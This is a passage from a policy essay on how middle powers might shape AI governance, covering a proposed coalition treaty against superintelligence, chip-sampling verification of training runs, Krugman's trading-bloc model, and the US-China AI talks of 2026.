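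The treaty would take effect once its signatories had 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population, so early joiners would not have to pay while the coalition is still weak. The population threshold is harder to meet, because the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a quarter of world GDP but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. They would need India, which has just signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI technology, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

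The proposal has other weaknesses. Its supporters accept that it has to work early, because superpowers that believed superintelligence was near might accept even total isolation. Washington could also offer members separate deals, as it could with a joint laboratory, and members would have more to lose under this proposal because they would be giving up American AI services as well as chips. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but concede that the coalition would last only if its leaders truly believed in the danger. The self-defence clause is the most troubling part, because a government that used it to bomb a data centre could start the war the coalition was meant to prevent.

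Other advocates of restraint want the superpowers involved from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the American research institute MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. MIRI argues elsewhere that this could work without every country, provided the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. Their position in the chip supply chain would give the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan a natural role. That position might even be more useful here than in a dispute with Washington, because both superpowers would want them to use it and neither would retaliate.

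Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is surely true of a government that expects this result, but governments disagree about how likely it is.

A ban would rule out a joint frontier laboratory, so ministers who want a ban should decide that before they buy 3 million chips. A joint laboratory could still operate under a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay that recommends a verified slowdown between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A pool could own one of those companies, and would find the slower pace much easier to match.

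### Verifying and mediating

The Astralis Foundation sees a cheaper role for middle powers, as independent evaluators of models and neutral parties who could verify an agreement. It assumes that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will almost certainly be American or Chinese. Its programme, which took applications until 23 October, will give out about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how middle powers can make AI safer. Leicht and Bengio both advise the programme, although they disagree about a joint laboratory. Leicht thinks such a laboratory would cost about $500 billion, or 50,000 times the programme's budget.

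Verification does not need a frontier model because checking a training run takes far less compute than carrying it out. In a method the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors collect the records from a random sample of chips and ask the owner for the training history that produced them. They then rerun short pieces of that history on their own machines to see if the fingerprints match. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret project, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This holds even at a site with half a million chips, but sampling cannot find undeclared data centres.

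Sweden set a good precedent for this role. It gave up its own nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s but kept its experts. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, a group of scientists began to work out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect underground nuclear tests. Their work became the basis for monitoring the comprehensive test ban of 1996. That took twenty years, and the treaty has still not entered into force, so technical help from a neutral country cannot replace the great powers' consent.

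Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, even though Britain has no comparable developer. But China might not accept inspectors from a Five Eyes member. Singapore looks more suitable, since Astralis Foundation credits it with bringing American and Chinese researchers together on a common safety agenda, though that was before it became a founder of Pax Silica. Neutrality may get harder. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that middle powers can deal with both sides if the leaders treat AI mainly as a product to sell, but that if the leaders restrict it for military reasons, each country will have to choose a patron and prove that it does not leak secrets.

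Owning a frontier laboratory would give a country a conflict of interest as an inspector. Its officials would see the leaders' methods and could pass them to their own engineers, and its government would gain whenever an inspection slowed a competitor. A pool that wanted both to run a laboratory and to inspect others would have to keep the two roles strictly apart, and Washington and Beijing might still doubt that they were separate. Engineers with experience of large training runs would make better inspectors, but a country can hire them without building its own laboratory.

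Publishing what evaluators find may also raise the risk of disaster. In the table above, with µ = 4, two teams that know each other's capabilities cause a disaster in 12 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent when each knows only its own. With µ = 1, knowing each other's capabilities is safer. A treaty inspector should therefore probably report whether developers are keeping to the limits, but not who is ahead.

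### The comparison with trading blocs

Economists have argued about a similar question since the early 1990s, when Europe and North America were both forming regional trade areas. Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether such blocs were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" on the way to global free trade.

Paul Krugman's *Is Bilateralism Bad?* (1991) models a world of many small, identical regions, each making its own goods, divided into equal trading blocs. Trade is free within a bloc, and each bloc sets the tariff on outside goods that benefits it most. World welfare is highest with one bloc, which amounts to global free trade. It falls as the number of blocs rises to about three, then recovers as the number grows further.

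This happens because larger blocs have more market power and charge higher tariffs, but more of the world's trade takes place inside them. With very many tiny blocs, nearly everything people buy is foreign and carries the same tariff, so tariffs hardly affect which goods they choose. With three blocs, a third of all goods are free of tariffs, and buyers often pick a worse product because it comes from inside their bloc.

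How bad three blocs are depends on how easily buyers switch between regions' goods. If they buy 4 per cent less of one region's goods, relative to another's, when the relative price rises by 1 per cent, three is the worst number of blocs in Krugman's equations, but only slightly worse than two. Welfare is 5.0 per cent below its free-trade level with two blocs, 5.4 per cent below with three, 5.1 per cent below with four and 2.9 per cent below with ten.

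Krugman's result does not apply directly to AI. His blocs are equal in size and do harm through tariffs, while a third AI bloc would be by far the smallest and would do harm, if at all, by making the others hurry. His model also rules out negotiations between the blocs, which a global agreement would require. The result is still suggestive, because in both his model and the race model, cooperation among the existing rivals brings far more benefit than keeping a third one out.

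The political side of the trade debate is closer to the AI case. Members of a bloc may lose interest in a wider agreement because they already have most of what they wanted, much as strong fallbacks can prevent a deal between a pool and a leader. Or outsiders may lose so much from being excluded that they ask to join, which increases the losses for those still outside. Richard Baldwin called this a domino effect, and the coalition against superintelligence relies on the same mechanism.

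The evidence from trade is mixed. Nuno Limão found in 2006 that the United States had cut its general tariffs less on goods it already imported from preferred partners. But two years later Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas found that Latin American countries in free trade areas went on to lower their tariffs for outsiders as well. The terms of membership presumably matter. An AI pool that admitted anyone who accepted its safety rules would be more likely to lead to a wider agreement than one that kept its models for its founders.

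### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing have started to talk about AI without the middle powers. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold a new round of safety talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the idea because the talks would also show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable.

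Xi Jinping visited Washington in September for a summit that ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late on 25 September, however, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese statement calls it AI (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

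In mid-November the two governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi wanted the two countries to deal with security risks and keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

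These steps are modest, and none of them limits what anyone may build. Trump's position suggests that the main obstacle to a global agreement is American policy rather than the number of developers, so a third laboratory is unlikely to spoil an agreement that the United States rejects.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has tried hardest to get the middle powers involved. He met Xi on 17 November and called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). At the APEC summit he proposed common ways to monitor AI and to share lessons from incidents. Canada's account of the meeting with Xi includes a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes. Eight days earlier, his office had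 published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes a common responsibility to build AI that is safe and widely available. Middle powers therefore take part in the large meetings where governments make declarations, but not in the bilateral dialogue.

Newman (2026) overstates the role of private firms in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* by arguing that they, not states, are writing the rules. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market. But companies influence what governments consider possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In November he proposed American legislation that would put outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.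 If the wait applied only to American companies, a pool could gain two or three months on them with each generation. The evaluators might matter more for middle powers, because an American law could also recognise foreign testing institutes.

A pool would probably get a seat in the bilateral talks only if its models were good enough to undermine a deal that excluded it. That is years away at best, and the first rules may be in place by then. Some middle powers have a stronger claim to a seat because they control the supply of chips, but only if the leaders decide to limit compute and need help counting it. Joining the incident channel would be easier. A faulty or stolen American model could disrupt Canadian hospitals as quickly as Chinese ones, and the United States and China could easily send the same warning to Canada, Britain and the EU.
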